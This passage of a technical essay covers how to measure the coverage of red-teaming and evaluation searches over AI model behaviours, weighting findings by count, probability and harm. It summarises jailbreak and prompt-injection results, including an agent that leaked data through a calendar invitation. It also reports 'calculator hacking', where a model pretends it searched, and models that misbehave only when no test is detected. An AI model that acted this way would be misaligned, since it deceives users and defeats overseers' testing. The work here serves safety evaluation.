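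An example from their tutorial shows how much criticality can matter. Users run operation A 90% of the time and operation B 10% of the time. Each operation has ten faults, and the team has ten hours, enough to fix ten of the twenty. The tutorial weights the remaining faults by use. The table's last column and last row add a case in which a failure of B does 100 times as much harm as a failure of A.

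| Hours on A | Hours on B | Remaining faults, weighted by use | Remaining faults, weighted by use and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 54.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.8 | 90.9 |
| 0 | 10 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

Dividing the time according to use gives the best result when all failures are equally harmful and the worst when B's failures are much more harmful.

### Estimating the harm of unseen behaviours

The Good-Turing method estimates the probability of unseen behaviours by dividing the number of singletons by the sample size n. Replacing that number with the singletons' total severity gives an estimate of expected harm:

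estimated unseen harm = total severity of the singletons ÷ n

The derivation is the same as for the unweighted estimate, except that each term is multiplied by the behaviour's severity, s. The expected unseen harm is the sum of s × p × (1 − p)ⁿ over the repertoire, and the expected estimate is the sum of s × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so the two are again almost equal.

For a sample of 10,000 interactions from the invented repertoire, the expected estimate and the expected unseen harm are both about 1.0 units per interaction. But hardly any sample gives an estimate close to the true value.

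| Times the catastrophic behaviour appears | Share of samples | Typical estimate | True unseen harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Once | 1% | 100 | 0.01 |
| Twice or more | 0.005% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In 99% of samples, the singletons are about ten behaviours of severity 10, so the estimate is 100 ÷ 10,000, or about a hundredth of the true figure. In nearly all the other samples, the catastrophic behaviour is a singleton and adds 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 to the estimate. The estimate of unseen harm is then enormous, even though the tester has just found the behaviour responsible for most of that harm.

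A larger sample helps less than one might expect. With a million interactions, the catastrophic behaviour is absent from 37% of samples, and the estimate is then about 0.004 when the true value is about 1.004. In another 37%, the behaviour appears exactly once, and the estimate is about 1.004 when the true value is about 0.004. The estimate is close only in the remaining 26%, where the behaviour appears at least twice.

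The sample also doesn't show how unreliable the estimate is. From the singletons in a typical sample of 10,000, a tester would estimate unseen harm at about 0.01 with a standard error of 0.003, but the true standard deviation across samples is about 10.

The unweighted estimate avoids this problem because one singleton can change it by only 0.0001, compared with 100 for the harm-weighted estimate. If the tester can set a maximum severity, they can multiply it by an upper limit on the missing mass to get an upper limit on unseen harm. With a maximum severity of 1,000,000 and the 95% limit of 0.052 from the previous section, the result is 52,000 units per interaction. This limit is valid but about 50,000 times the true figure.

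Ecologists have derived the same kind of weighted estimate for evolutionary history. In *Deciphering the enigma of undetected species, phylogenetic, and functional diversity*, Chao, Chiu and colleagues (2017) measure evolutionary history by the total branch length of the tree connecting a community's species. If g₁ is the total length of the branches seen once, their version of Good-Turing implies that g₁ ÷ n estimates the sum of length times abundance over the unseen branches. Replacing length with severity gives the harm-weighted formula.

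They then estimate the total length of the unseen branches, which corresponds to weighting by severity alone. If g₂ is the total length of the branches seen twice, a lower bound is approximately g₁² ÷ (2 × g₂). This can be extremely large and variable when g₂ is small, so they give another formula for that case:

g₁ × (f₁ − 1) ÷ (2 × (f₂ + 1))

As before, f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of singletons and doubletons. For the invented sample, the formula estimates unseen severity at 100 × 9 ÷ 2, or 450 units, while the true figure is about 1.01 million.

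Chao and colleagues also derive a functional version, which weights pairs of species by how much their traits differ. It estimates the total trait difference across pairs in which the sample missed one or both species. Like the others, it is a lower bound in theory.

Chao and colleagues show that the estimate of unseen branch length is nearly unbiased if all the rare branches are about equally abundant. The invented repertoire meets the equivalent condition because its rare behaviours are all equally likely, but the estimate still fails because one behaviour has nearly all the severity. Evolutionary trees are less prone to this problem because no branch can be longer than the tree is deep, whereas severity has no natural limit. They also note that total branch length usually correlates closely with the number of species.

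### Where severity figures come from

Once a tester has found a behaviour, somebody has to decide how severe it is. One approach is to grade the consequences of what the model did. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) does this for AI agents with access to a user's email, calendar and files. The agents read documents in which an attacker has hidden instructions, and the paper grades each test run by its worst result.

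| Level | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing harmful |
| 1 | Attempted a harmful action, but a control blocked it |
| 2 | Did something reversible that affected only the user |
| 3 | Did something irreversible that affected only the user |
| 4 | Affected another person, an external address or shared data |
| 5 | Gave someone new access or privileges |
| 6 | Carried out a series of harmful actions of increasing severity |

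The grades showed a failure that the usual success rate had missed. After a defence removed dangerous tools, the benchmark's measured attack success rate on GPT-4o mini fell from 40% to zero. But in one run, the agent could no longer send an email, so it passed the information to the attacker through a calendar invitation. The benchmark checked only for an email and counted the attack as unsuccessful, while the attack was level 4 on the severity scale.

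Three AI judges also graded 188 runs from plain descriptions and agreed with a rule-based program in 86% to 97% of cases. Agreement was lowest for the most serious cases. All three judges graded every level 6 series as level 4 because they recognised the worst single action but missed the escalation.

This scale is *ordinal*, meaning that it ranks outcomes without measuring how much worse one is than another, which is a problem for any score that adds severities together. Another defence, which marks untrusted text with delimiters, reduced the number of level 4 runs from 30 to 24 out of 50, but level 5 runs rose from zero to one and level 6 runs from one to two. If each of these runs scores its level number, the total falls from 126 to 113 and the defence seems to help. If each level is ten times as bad as the one below, the total rises from 1.3 million to 2.34 million. Both scoring methods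 rank the outcomes in the same order, so the scale cannot show whether the defence reduced harm. The counts are also too small to show a reliable change in the most severe outcomes.

Some red-teaming tools add ratings anyway. *CART* (2026) rates each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, for how widely the damage spreads and for how easily testers can reproduce it. It then takes a weighted average of these ratings and the judge's confidence (rescaled to a maximum of 5). If the four weights are equal and the judge is fully confident, a catastrophic, far-reaching failure that is hard to reproduce (5, 5, 1) scores 4, the same as a moderate one that happens every time (3, 3, 5). The score is meant for deciding what to review first and may be adequate for that, but it cannot represent a millionfold difference in harm.

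Another solution is to rank failures by severity without giving the levels fixed ratios. *SkillDRE* (2026), a red-teaming method for the skills that agents use, compares versions of a skill by their number of high-severity findings. It breaks ties by the number of medium-severity findings, then by the number of low-severity ones. Weights can reproduce this order if they are far enough apart, as 100, 10 and 1 are when no version has more than nine medium or nine low findings.

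Smaller gaps between the weights can change the order. Among 1,703 pairs of versions, weights of 3, 2 and 1 reversed the intended order in 13 pairs and produced 66 ties. Equal weights reversed it in 107 pairs and produced 303 ties. In *SkillDRE*, no number of medium-severity findings can outweigh a single high-severity one. The paper describes this priority as a design choice, not a measurement of relative harm.

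Harms measured in money can be added, since two losses of $50 equal one of $100. This works best for harms that already have a price, such as wasted computing time. For an injury or a loss of privacy, somebody must choose the price, so the figure still depends on judgement.

Some developers may not score risks at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one company's framework implicitly prioritised severe harms, but found no indication that the company assigned even qualitative severity or probability scores to its risk models.

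### Criticism of risk matrices

A *risk matrix* is a grid with ratings of how often something happens on one axis and how severe it is on the other. Each cell has a priority such as low, medium or high. Companies and governments use these grids widely.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, a problem called range compression. Different users may also give opposite ratings to the same risks, because severity categories require judgement when the consequences are uncertain.

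Cox's most serious finding is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" for hazards whose severity rises as their frequency falls, because following it leads to worse decisions than choosing at random. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, with high starting at 0.5, and every hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 rates high only on severity, so it gets medium priority, although its risk is only 0.09. One with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 rates low on both axes, so it gets low priority, although its risk is 0.14. In this example, every medium-priority hazard has a smaller risk than every low-priority one.

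Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that this pattern is common because risk management makes serious harms rarer. The same is probably true of AI models if developers work hardest to remove the worst behaviours.

They tested Cox's criticism on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The data had the troublesome pattern, a correlation of −0.81 between frequency and severity. Range compression was severe, with calculated risks in the low-risk category running from about 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference. But the matrix never put a real infection in a higher category than one with a greater calculated risk. That error appeared only when the researchers added invented data points that fitted the trend. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were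 rated medium, while a real virus with a risk of 3 was rated low.

Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that organisations should keep using matrices to start discussions, but not to make the decision. They also cite an international risk standard, which notes that nobody can say how many low risks equal a medium one. This limitation rules out using matrix ratings as weights in a coverage score.

Several replies to Cox try to improve the scales. Vatanpour and colleagues report that Levine (2012) recommended logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the frequency or severity by a constant factor. A water safety programme in Alberta gives each frequency and severity category a number in advance and multiplies the two. This method probably avoids worse-than-random rankings, but the quality of its results depends on the numbers chosen.

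How people read the scales also matters. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants, in which matrices were not always better than plain text. When each category represented a much larger quantity than the last, labels that grew at the same rate, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, improved understanding.

In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) propose a stricter method for weather warnings. Forecasters estimate the probability of reaching each of several severity thresholds, such as 100, 150 and 200 millimetres of rain in a day. Each category includes the worse ones, so "moderate or worse" includes severe and extreme rain.

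They illustrate why this matters with a service that warns only when a category's probability reaches 10%. With separate categories, the service gives no warning if moderate, severe and extreme outcomes each have a 9% chance, but it does warn if a moderate outcome has an 11% chance and there is no chance of anything worse. With overlapping categories, it also warns in the first case, because the chance of at least a moderate outcome is 27%.

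A tester could describe a behaviour in the same way, by estimating how likely one occurrence is to cause at least $1,000, $1 million or $1 billion of damage. This would preserve uncertainty that a single severity figure leaves out. Taggart and Wilke also provide scoring rules that reward accurate forecasts. Those rules require outcomes to compare with the forecasts, and there are many more recorded outcomes for rainfall than for AI catastrophes.

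### When one severity figure decides the score

Uncertainty about severity matters little if every plausible figure leads to the same conclusion. A tester can check this by recalculating the score with different severity figures, which is called a *sensitivity analysis*. The table shows the results of changing the figure for the catastrophic behaviour while keeping the rest of the invented repertoire the same.

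| Severity of the catastrophic behaviour | Coverage of the random sample | Coverage if only the catastrophic behaviour is found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 90.1% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 83.3% | 8.4% |
| 100,000 | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 8.9% | 90.2% |
| 10,000,000 | 1.0% | 98.9% |

The random sample scores better than the other search if the severity is below about 99,000, and worse if it is above. Experts who agreed only that the severity lay between 10,000 and 10,000,000 could not say which search had covered more of the risk. They could say only that the random sample had covered between 1% and 83% of it. Errors in the behaviour's probability have almost the same effect as errors in its severity, because its expected harm is the product of the two.

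The exact severity matters much less once a search has found the catastrophic behaviour. If the tester adds it to the 119 behaviours in the random sample, coverage is between 90.9% and 99.9% for every severity in the table.

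## Which search methods each score rewards

Each score favours searches that are good at finding the behaviours it weights most. A tester who knows how often a search reveals each behaviour can therefore work out which score will make that search look best.

### The expected gain from one more trial

A trial is one use of a search method, such as reading one conversation or sending one test prompt. The method's *detection rate* for a behaviour, d, is the chance that one trial reveals it. If w is the behaviour's weight, the next trial adds this much weight, on average, to the behaviours found:

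expected gain = sum of (d × w) over all behaviours not yet found

Dividing by the total weight of the repertoire gives the expected rise in coverage. The score sets the weights, and the search method sets the detection rates, so changing the score can change which method is best.

Random sampling detects each behaviour at a rate equal to its deployment probability, p. The expected gain is the missing mass if every behaviour has a weight of 1, and the sum of p² if each is weighted by p. Common behaviours make up nearly all of that sum. In the invented repertoire, the first random interaction gains 0.081 of the deployment probability on average, while a prompt that triggers a randomly chosen one of the thousand rare behaviours gains only 0.000001. Random sampling is therefore about 80,000 times as good by probability at this stage.

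After 10,000 random interactions, the tester has found all the common and uncommon behaviours. The prompt for a randomly chosen rare behaviour is now 1,000 times as likely as one more random interaction to reveal each remaining behaviour, so it adds about 1,000 times as much to the score, whichever score the tester uses.

Now suppose the tester can write a prompt that triggers the catastrophic behaviour 1% of the time and never reveals any other unseen behaviour. This prompt raises the count and probability scores only ten times as much as a random interaction does, but it raises the harm score about 9,900 times as much. Compared with the varied prompt, it adds a hundredth as much to the count and probability scores and ten times as much to the harm score.

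### Three searches on the invented repertoire

The table compares three complete searches. The random sample is the one from the first section. The diversity search looks for outputs unlike the earlier ones and finds 5 common, 50 uncommon and 600 ordinary rare behaviours. The targeted search looks for severe harm and finds the catastrophic behaviour and four ordinary rare ones.

| Search | Behaviours found | By count | By probability | By harm |
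|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 10,000 | 119 | 10.7% | 99.9% | 8.9% |
| Diversity search | 655 | 59% | 50% | 5% |
| Targeted search | 5 | 0.5% | 0.0005% | 90% |

Each search method ranks first on one score. The diversity search misses half of the common behaviours because it gets no credit for finding the same behaviour twice and doesn't favour the inputs users send most often. The targeted search finds almost none of the behaviours a user is likely to encounter.

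The diversity search scores badly by harm only because we assumed that it missed the catastrophic behaviour. If that behaviour were as easy to find as the other rare ones, the search would find it about 60% of the time. It would score 95% when it did, and about 59% on average. Diversity search therefore covers risk poorly mainly when severe behaviours are harder to trigger than mild ones, which is likely in a model trained to refuse dangerous requests.

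A tester who ran both the random sample and the targeted search would score 11.2% by count, 99.9% by probability and 99.1% by harm.

### Operational testing and debug testing

Software engineers have argued for decades about whether to sample real use or look for failures. In 1998, Frankl and colleagues called these operational testing and debug testing. Only a small minority of organisations relied on operational testing at the time. The Cleanroom development method had largely abandoned debug testing, an idea that alarmed experienced developers of flight-control software.

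They compared the approaches by *delivered reliability*, which depends on the chance that the program fails in use after testers have fixed every failure they found. The simplest case is a program with a single failure region, meaning a set of failing inputs that one change fixes. Users hit it with probability q, and a debug test hits it with probability d. The region survives T tests only if every test misses it, so the expected failure probability afterwards is:

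operational testing: q × (1 − q)ᵀ

debug testing: q × (1 − d)ᵀ

A debug test reveals a given failure with probability d, and an operational test reveals it with probability q. For the same number of tests, debug testing is better if d is greater than q. If debug tests cost more, the tester can afford fewer of them. Debug testing is then better, when d and q are small, if d times the number of debug tests exceeds q times the number of operational tests. For example, a targeted prompt that costs 50 times as much to write and check as a sampled conversation is worth the money if it is more than 50 times as likely to reveal the failure.

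For a program with several separate failure regions, the expected failure probability is the sum of these terms. The model assumes that testers notice every failure and that every fix works completely.

When there are several regions, the method that finds more failures can leave the system less reliable. Suppose every harmful behaviour in the invented repertoire counts as a failure. One tester samples 1,000 random interactions. Another uses a red-teaming tool, and each of its prompts triggers one of the thousand rare behaviours at random. Both then fix the failures they found.

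| Method, with 1,000 trials | Failures found | Failure probability left | Expected harm left per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | 0 | 10.0% | 1.11 |
| Random sampling | 64 | 3.7% | 1.05 |
| Red-teaming tool | 632 | 9.9% | 0.47 |

After random sampling, the 99 uncommon behaviours still account for 3.6 percentage points of the failure probability, and the rare ones for 0.1. The tool finds ten times as many failures but hardly changes how often the model fails. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare", in which testers fix one problem after another but the program barely improves.

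The ranking reverses in the last column because the tool has a 63% chance of finding the catastrophic behaviour in 1,000 trials, while random sampling has a 0.1% chance. The tool's 0.47 is a weighted average of two outcomes, about 0.10 if it finds that behaviour and 1.10 if it doesn't. Frankl and colleagues leave severity out of their model, though they note that the model could be applied separately to failures of each level of severity.

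#### When good intuition is not enough

An average can also hide how often a method meets a target. Frankl and colleagues imagine a program that fails 1.5% of the time. One large failure region accounts for 1 percentage point and five small ones for 0.1 points each. Its testers have six tests and want to reduce the failure probability to 1%, which requires fixing either the large region or all five small ones.

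The debug tester runs one test in the part of the input space around each region. In every case below, the test around the large region has a 1% chance of hitting it. The cases differ in how likely the tester is to hit the small regions.

| Testing method | Chance of finding any failure | Average failure probability left | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 8.7% | 1.44% | 5.8% |
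| Debug, always hits each small region | 100% | 0.99% | 100% |
| Debug, 70% chance for each small region | 99.8% | 1.14% | 17.6% |
| Debug, 50% chance for each small region | 96.9% | 1.24% | 4.1% |
| Debug, always hits four small regions, 1% chance for the fifth | 100% | 1.09% | 2.0% |

The paper prints the second average as 0.10%, but its own failure rates give 0.99%.

A tester with a 50% chance of hitting each small region is 500 times as likely to find it as an operational tester. This tester almost always finds something, but is less likely than the operational tester to reach the target. Frankl and colleagues admit that the example is contrived, and its failure rates are far higher than those of highly reliable software. But it shows that a long list of findings can be weak evidence that a model is safe enough.

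#### How to divide the effort

Frankl and colleagues also ask how a tester should divide a fixed total detection rate among failure regions. The best division makes this quantity equal for every region that gets any of the effort:

q × (1 − d)ᵀ⁻¹

Replacing q with another coverage score's weight gives the best division of effort for that score. Suppose each trial reveals exactly one of the thousand rare behaviours and the tester can choose each behaviour's probability. By count, every behaviour has the same weight, so each should get 0.1% of the effort. By harm, the catastrophic behaviour has 100,000 times the weight of any other, and its best share of the effort depends on the number of trials.

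| Number of trials | Best share of effort for the catastrophic behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |

A harm-based score rewards a narrow search when trials are few or when the worst behaviour is hard to trigger even on purpose. Otherwise, a small share of the trials will almost certainly find the catastrophic behaviour, and the rest can go to other behaviours. This reasoning assumes that the tester knows what the behaviours are and how to trigger them, which is seldom true of the worst ones.

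#### Very rare failures

When failures are extremely rare in use, operational tests almost never produce one, so they give developers nothing to fix. Frankl and colleagues conclude that only debug testing then offers any hope of further improvement. Debug testing may still not help, because the tests may target the wrong failures or ones too rare to matter.

Testers also cannot tell from debug testing whether it has worked. Suppose 10,000 targeted prompts produce no catastrophe. That would be strong evidence that no catastrophic behaviour exists if each prompt had a 1% chance of triggering any that did, but no evidence if the chance was zero, and the tester doesn't know the chance. Operational testing has a known relationship to real use, but demonstrating very high reliability with it would take an infeasible number of tests.

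Frankl and colleagues also mention preliminary results suggesting that debug testing may give more variable results than operational testing, even when it does better on average over many programs. A debug tester may therefore be more likely to release a program with an unacceptable failure rate.

### Diversity search on language models

Diversity searches for language models usually define variety with a grid. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) placed prompts on a 25-by-25 grid. One axis measured how indirect the request was, from a plain question to a metaphor or hypothetical. The other measured how much authority the writer claimed, from none to an administrator's.

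The study used MAP-Elites, a *quality-diversity* algorithm, which searches for the best example of each kind instead of the best overall. It starts from 100 prompts, then repeatedly picks one from the grid, changes it, sends the changed prompt to the target model and places it in the cell that matches its style. If the cell already holds a prompt, the algorithm keeps whichever produced the more harmful response. Two AI judges rated harm from 0 to 1 in ten categories, and the highest category rating became the score.

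Each method had 15,000 queries per model. The table gives the share of the 625 cells that each method filled and the number of cells with a harm score above 0.5. PAIR uses an attacking model that rewrites its prompts based on the replies, and TAP adds a branching search.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: filled | Llama-3-8B: harmful cells | GPT-OSS-20B: filled | GPT-OSS-20B: harmful cells | GPT-5-Mini: filled | GPT-5-Mini: harmful cells |
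|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.3% | 30 | 0.8% | 3 | 9.0% | 0 |
| TAP | 41.8% | 255 | 25.6% | 68 | 30.1% | 0 |
| PAIR | 61.4% | 291 | 63.2% | 73 | 58.6% | 0 |
| MAP-Elites | 63.0% | 370 | 36.3% | 146 | 72.3% | 0 |

The highest coverage in the study, 72.3%, came with no harmful cells. A cell counts as filled whatever the model replied, so coverage measures how thoroughly the search varied its prompts. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled far more of the grid, but MAP-Elites found twice as many harmful cells.

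Munshi and colleagues also tested GCG, which uses a model's gradients to build attack strings. They report that it found 173 harmful cells on Llama-3-8B but filled only 7.2% of the grid, or 45 cells, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

The grid describes inputs, so its coverage differs from the share of behaviours found. The 370 harmful cells on Llama-3-8B could all show the same behaviour in response to differently worded requests. Two different behaviours in one cell would count once, because the algorithm keeps only the worse prompt. Adding the ten harm categories as a third axis would separate some such behaviours but raise the number of cells to 6,250.

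The zeros for GPT-5-Mini depend on the threshold. Its average harm score was 0.47 and its highest was 0.50, so most of its filled cells would have counted as harmful at a threshold of 0.4.

Variety can also help a search with a specific aim, as it did when Sheshadri and colleagues used auditing agents to identify planted behaviours.

### Targeted search on language models

A targeted search starts from a description of a behaviour and looks for inputs that produce it. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) trains language models to write many different inputs that produce the same behaviour.

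Rare behaviours make this training difficult. If a prompt produces the behaviour in one response out of 10,000, an agent that samples a few responses will almost never see it, so it cannot distinguish that prompt from a useless one. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, addressed this with a *propensity bound*. According to *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, the method samples from a separate proposal model to give the agent a smoother reward.

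The logic resembles Gutjahr's importance sampling. In the simplest version, the proposal model writes only replies that show the behaviour, and the tester calculates how likely the target model was to write each one. If the target gives every reply a thousandth of the probability that the proposal model gives it, the target shows the behaviour in at least one in a thousand responses on average. The true rate could be higher, because the proposal model may have missed other ways of showing the behaviour. The agent can learn from small improvements in this lower bound long before the behaviour appears in an ordinary sample.

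Transluce's search agents used the bound on open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* reports that the agents found previously unknown behaviours, including encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

Transluce's *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) combines targeted searches into a catalogue of more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour and 175,000 transcripts from six open-weight models. Some searches evolved prompts with access to the model's internals, and others generated and tested many prompts without that access. The researchers grouped similar prompts into patterns and sampled many more responses to estimate how often each behaviour appeared. The rates ran from 1% of responses to nearly all of them. These are elicitation probabilities for prompts that a search selected, so they don't measure how often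 users encounter the behaviour.

#### Steering the target's replies

*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) measured how much better targeting improves a search. It extends Bloom, an auditing tool that takes a description of a behaviour, invents scenarios in which the behaviour might appear, plays the user in each and has a judge rate the conversation from 0 to 10. The extension, WILT, revises the auditor's strategy using earlier ratings and changes how the target model selects words.

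At each step, WILT calculates two probabilities for every possible next token. One comes from the target model as usual, and the other from the same model with an instruction to show the behaviour. It then samples with:

probability of a token ∝ usual probability × (instructed probability)^β

When β is 0, the model behaves normally. Larger values favour tokens that suit the behaviour but are still plausible for the unprompted model. WILT also excludes tokens whose usual probability is below a fixed threshold.

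The main experiment looked for encouragement of self-harm in Qwen3.5-4B, using 100 scenarios and three turns per conversation. All methods in the table had the same computing budget, and the score is the average rating as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Average behaviour score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Bloom, best of eight attempts | 51.0% |
| Revising the auditor's strategy only | 66.2% |
| Steering the target's words only | 99.5% |
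| Both (WILT) | 100% |

The steered replies were not especially unlikely under the unsteered model, which gave WILT's tokens a geometric mean probability of 40%, compared with 27.5% for ordinary Bloom's.

WILT scored higher than ordinary Bloom in 30 of 32 combinations of four small open-weight models and eight behaviours. It found several conversations with the maximum rating in every combination, so by the observation standard it would have complete count-based coverage of those eight behaviours on all four models, although the average scores varied widely.

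Skapars and Manino warn that the average score measures how readily they can elicit a behaviour, which may differ from how often it occurs. They tested this by counting how many ordinary replies it took to match the score of one steered reply. The number ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5. For Qwen3.5-4B, steering raised the scores for political bias and self-harm encouragement by similar amounts (48 and 44 points), but matching one steered reply took 63 ordinary replies for political bias and 898 for self-harm encouragement.

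WILT needs access to the target's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It also tests only the scenarios that the auditor thinks of, so it should greatly raise the detection rate of behaviours that somebody has described but may do nothing for the rest.

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for categories of user query that lead a model to violate its developer's specification of its character. A category can be broad enough to arise in real use and still trigger the violation reliably. Such a search should score higher by deployment probability than one that finds isolated prompts, because a category receives more traffic than any single prompt in it.

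### Replaying real traffic

Replaying recent conversations with a new model is the closest a developer can get to random sampling before release. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They used replayed conversations to predict how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur, then compared the predictions with real traffic after release.

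They also compared replay with OpenAI's usual tests, the Production Benchmarks. These take prompts from production, but OpenAI chose cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Both methods therefore use real conversations and differ mainly in how they select them.

The rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of them, while the difficult prompts did so in seven, about as often as a coin toss. A test set that is good at provoking failures can still be a poor way to predict whether users will see more of them.

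Replay did less well against the simple forecast that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average error was no lower. It was mainly useful in the 11 categories where rates had changed, giving the better forecast in eight of them.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. An automated audit of replayed conversations would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This counts as a success by the observation standard, despite the large error in the later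 frequency estimate.

Replay also looks less like a test. Williams and colleagues used a GPT-5.2 detector to identify transcripts that came from evaluations. It flagged 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each traditional test they tried. If a model misbehaves only when it detects no sign of testing, a targeted search that is easy to recognise may almost never find the misbehaviour, however many prompts it sends.

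Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that may have changed. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results of tool calls in coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A GPT-5.4 judge, asked to pick the real session from a pair, initially chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original session, the matching code and other aids.

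Outside researchers rarely have private traffic, but they can replay public conversations. OpenAI cautions that people who volunteered to share their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects, and that usage has changed since. In tests on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Predictions from the public data were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons.

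Like any random sample, a replay will usually miss very rare failures, but a tester judged by probability-weighted coverage would have no incentive to find them.

### How to game each score

A tester can raise a coverage score without learning much about the model by choosing a search method that suits the score. Scoring by count favours searches that easily produce many different behaviours. In the invented repertoire, a search that found only the 999 ordinary rare behaviours would score 90% by count, but 0.1% by probability and 0.9% by harm. On a grid like that of Munshi and colleagues, a tester could fill cells with harmless exchanges. As explained earlier, splitting behaviours more finely raises the count without any search.

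Probability-weighted coverage rewards reading more ordinary traffic and including harmless behaviours in the repertoire. Finding the ten common behaviours, which are all harmless, gives a score of 90%, but it would add nothing if the repertoire contained only harmful behaviours. Very broad descriptions also raise the score, since a list with the single entry "replies to the user" would cover almost every interaction.

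The score also depends on which traffic is included. Williams and colleagues disclosed that they excluded business accounts, programming interfaces, coding agents and conversations with attached files, partly for privacy and technical reasons. A developer could report a higher score by quietly leaving out a product in which the model behaves unpredictably.

Risk-weighted coverage rewards testers who search for one frightening behaviour and then claim that little else matters. The targeted search scores 90% only because the invented repertoire has just one catastrophic behaviour. If it had a second with the same expected harm, true coverage would be 47%, but a tester who had never thought of that behaviour would still report 90%.

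The tester can also raise risk-weighted coverage by changing the severity figures. Suppose the random sample has found its usual 119 behaviours, and the tester raises the severity of one uncommon behaviour among them from 1 to 1,000. Risk-weighted coverage rises from 8.9% to 52% without any new discoveries.

An automated search may exploit the judge even if nobody intends it to. Chowdhury and colleagues found that searches often took advantage of gaps in the judge's instructions, especially when the behaviour was hard to elicit. An early version of their judge counted advice to apply ice to the skin as encouragement of self-harm. People reviewed the transcripts over several rounds, and an AI agent revised the instructions until the judge's labels consistently matched the reviewers' labels. Such errors are most damaging to a risk-weighted score, because one false report of a severe behaviour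 can outweigh hundreds of correct reports of mild ones.

There is also more than one way to turn ratings into a score. Anthropic reports its own Bloom results as the share of conversations rated at least 7 out of 10, while Skapars and Manino average the ratings. If every conversation were rated 6, Anthropic's measure would give 0% and averaging would give 60%.

A developer who wants a model to look safe has an incentive to choose a weak search. With ordinary Bloom, Qwen3.5-4B appeared more than 30 points safer than Llama-3.2-3B on reinforcing delusions, encouraging self-harm and giving dangerous medical advice. With WILT, the two models proved equally unsafe on all three.

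Tailoring a search to one model can distort a comparison in the same way. Anthropic advises caution about the failure rates from its own audits because the scenarios often contain details tuned to the models it searched. Another model may show a lower rate only because nobody has found the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

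## Estimating the probability of behaviours too rare to sample

Calculating risk-weighted coverage requires a probability for every severe behaviour, including those no test has shown. Testers can estimate that probability, or at least put an upper limit on it, if someone has described the behaviour. For behaviours nobody has thought of, they can estimate only the missing mass, which is the total probability of all behaviours not yet seen in testing.

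### What a clean test rules out

If a behaviour has probability p, the chance that n independent trials all come back clean is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The catastrophic behaviour in the invented repertoire has a probability of one in a million, so a tester who runs 10,000 trials has a 1% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance would require about 3 million trials.

The same formula gives an upper limit on p after a clean test, which is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

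After 10,000 clean trials, the tester can be 95% confident that p is below 0.0003. That limit is 300 times the true value and would allow 300,000 catastrophes in each day's billion interactions. The matching limit on expected harm is 300 units per interaction. This is much tighter than the 52,000 units the tester could claim without naming the behaviour, but the true figure is 1. If the tester knows only that p lies between 0 and 0.0003, the risk-weighted coverage of the random sample could be anywhere from 0.03% to 91%.

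When a test finds no failures, developers often report the failure rate as zero. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded in 2,800 trials. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about one in 930.

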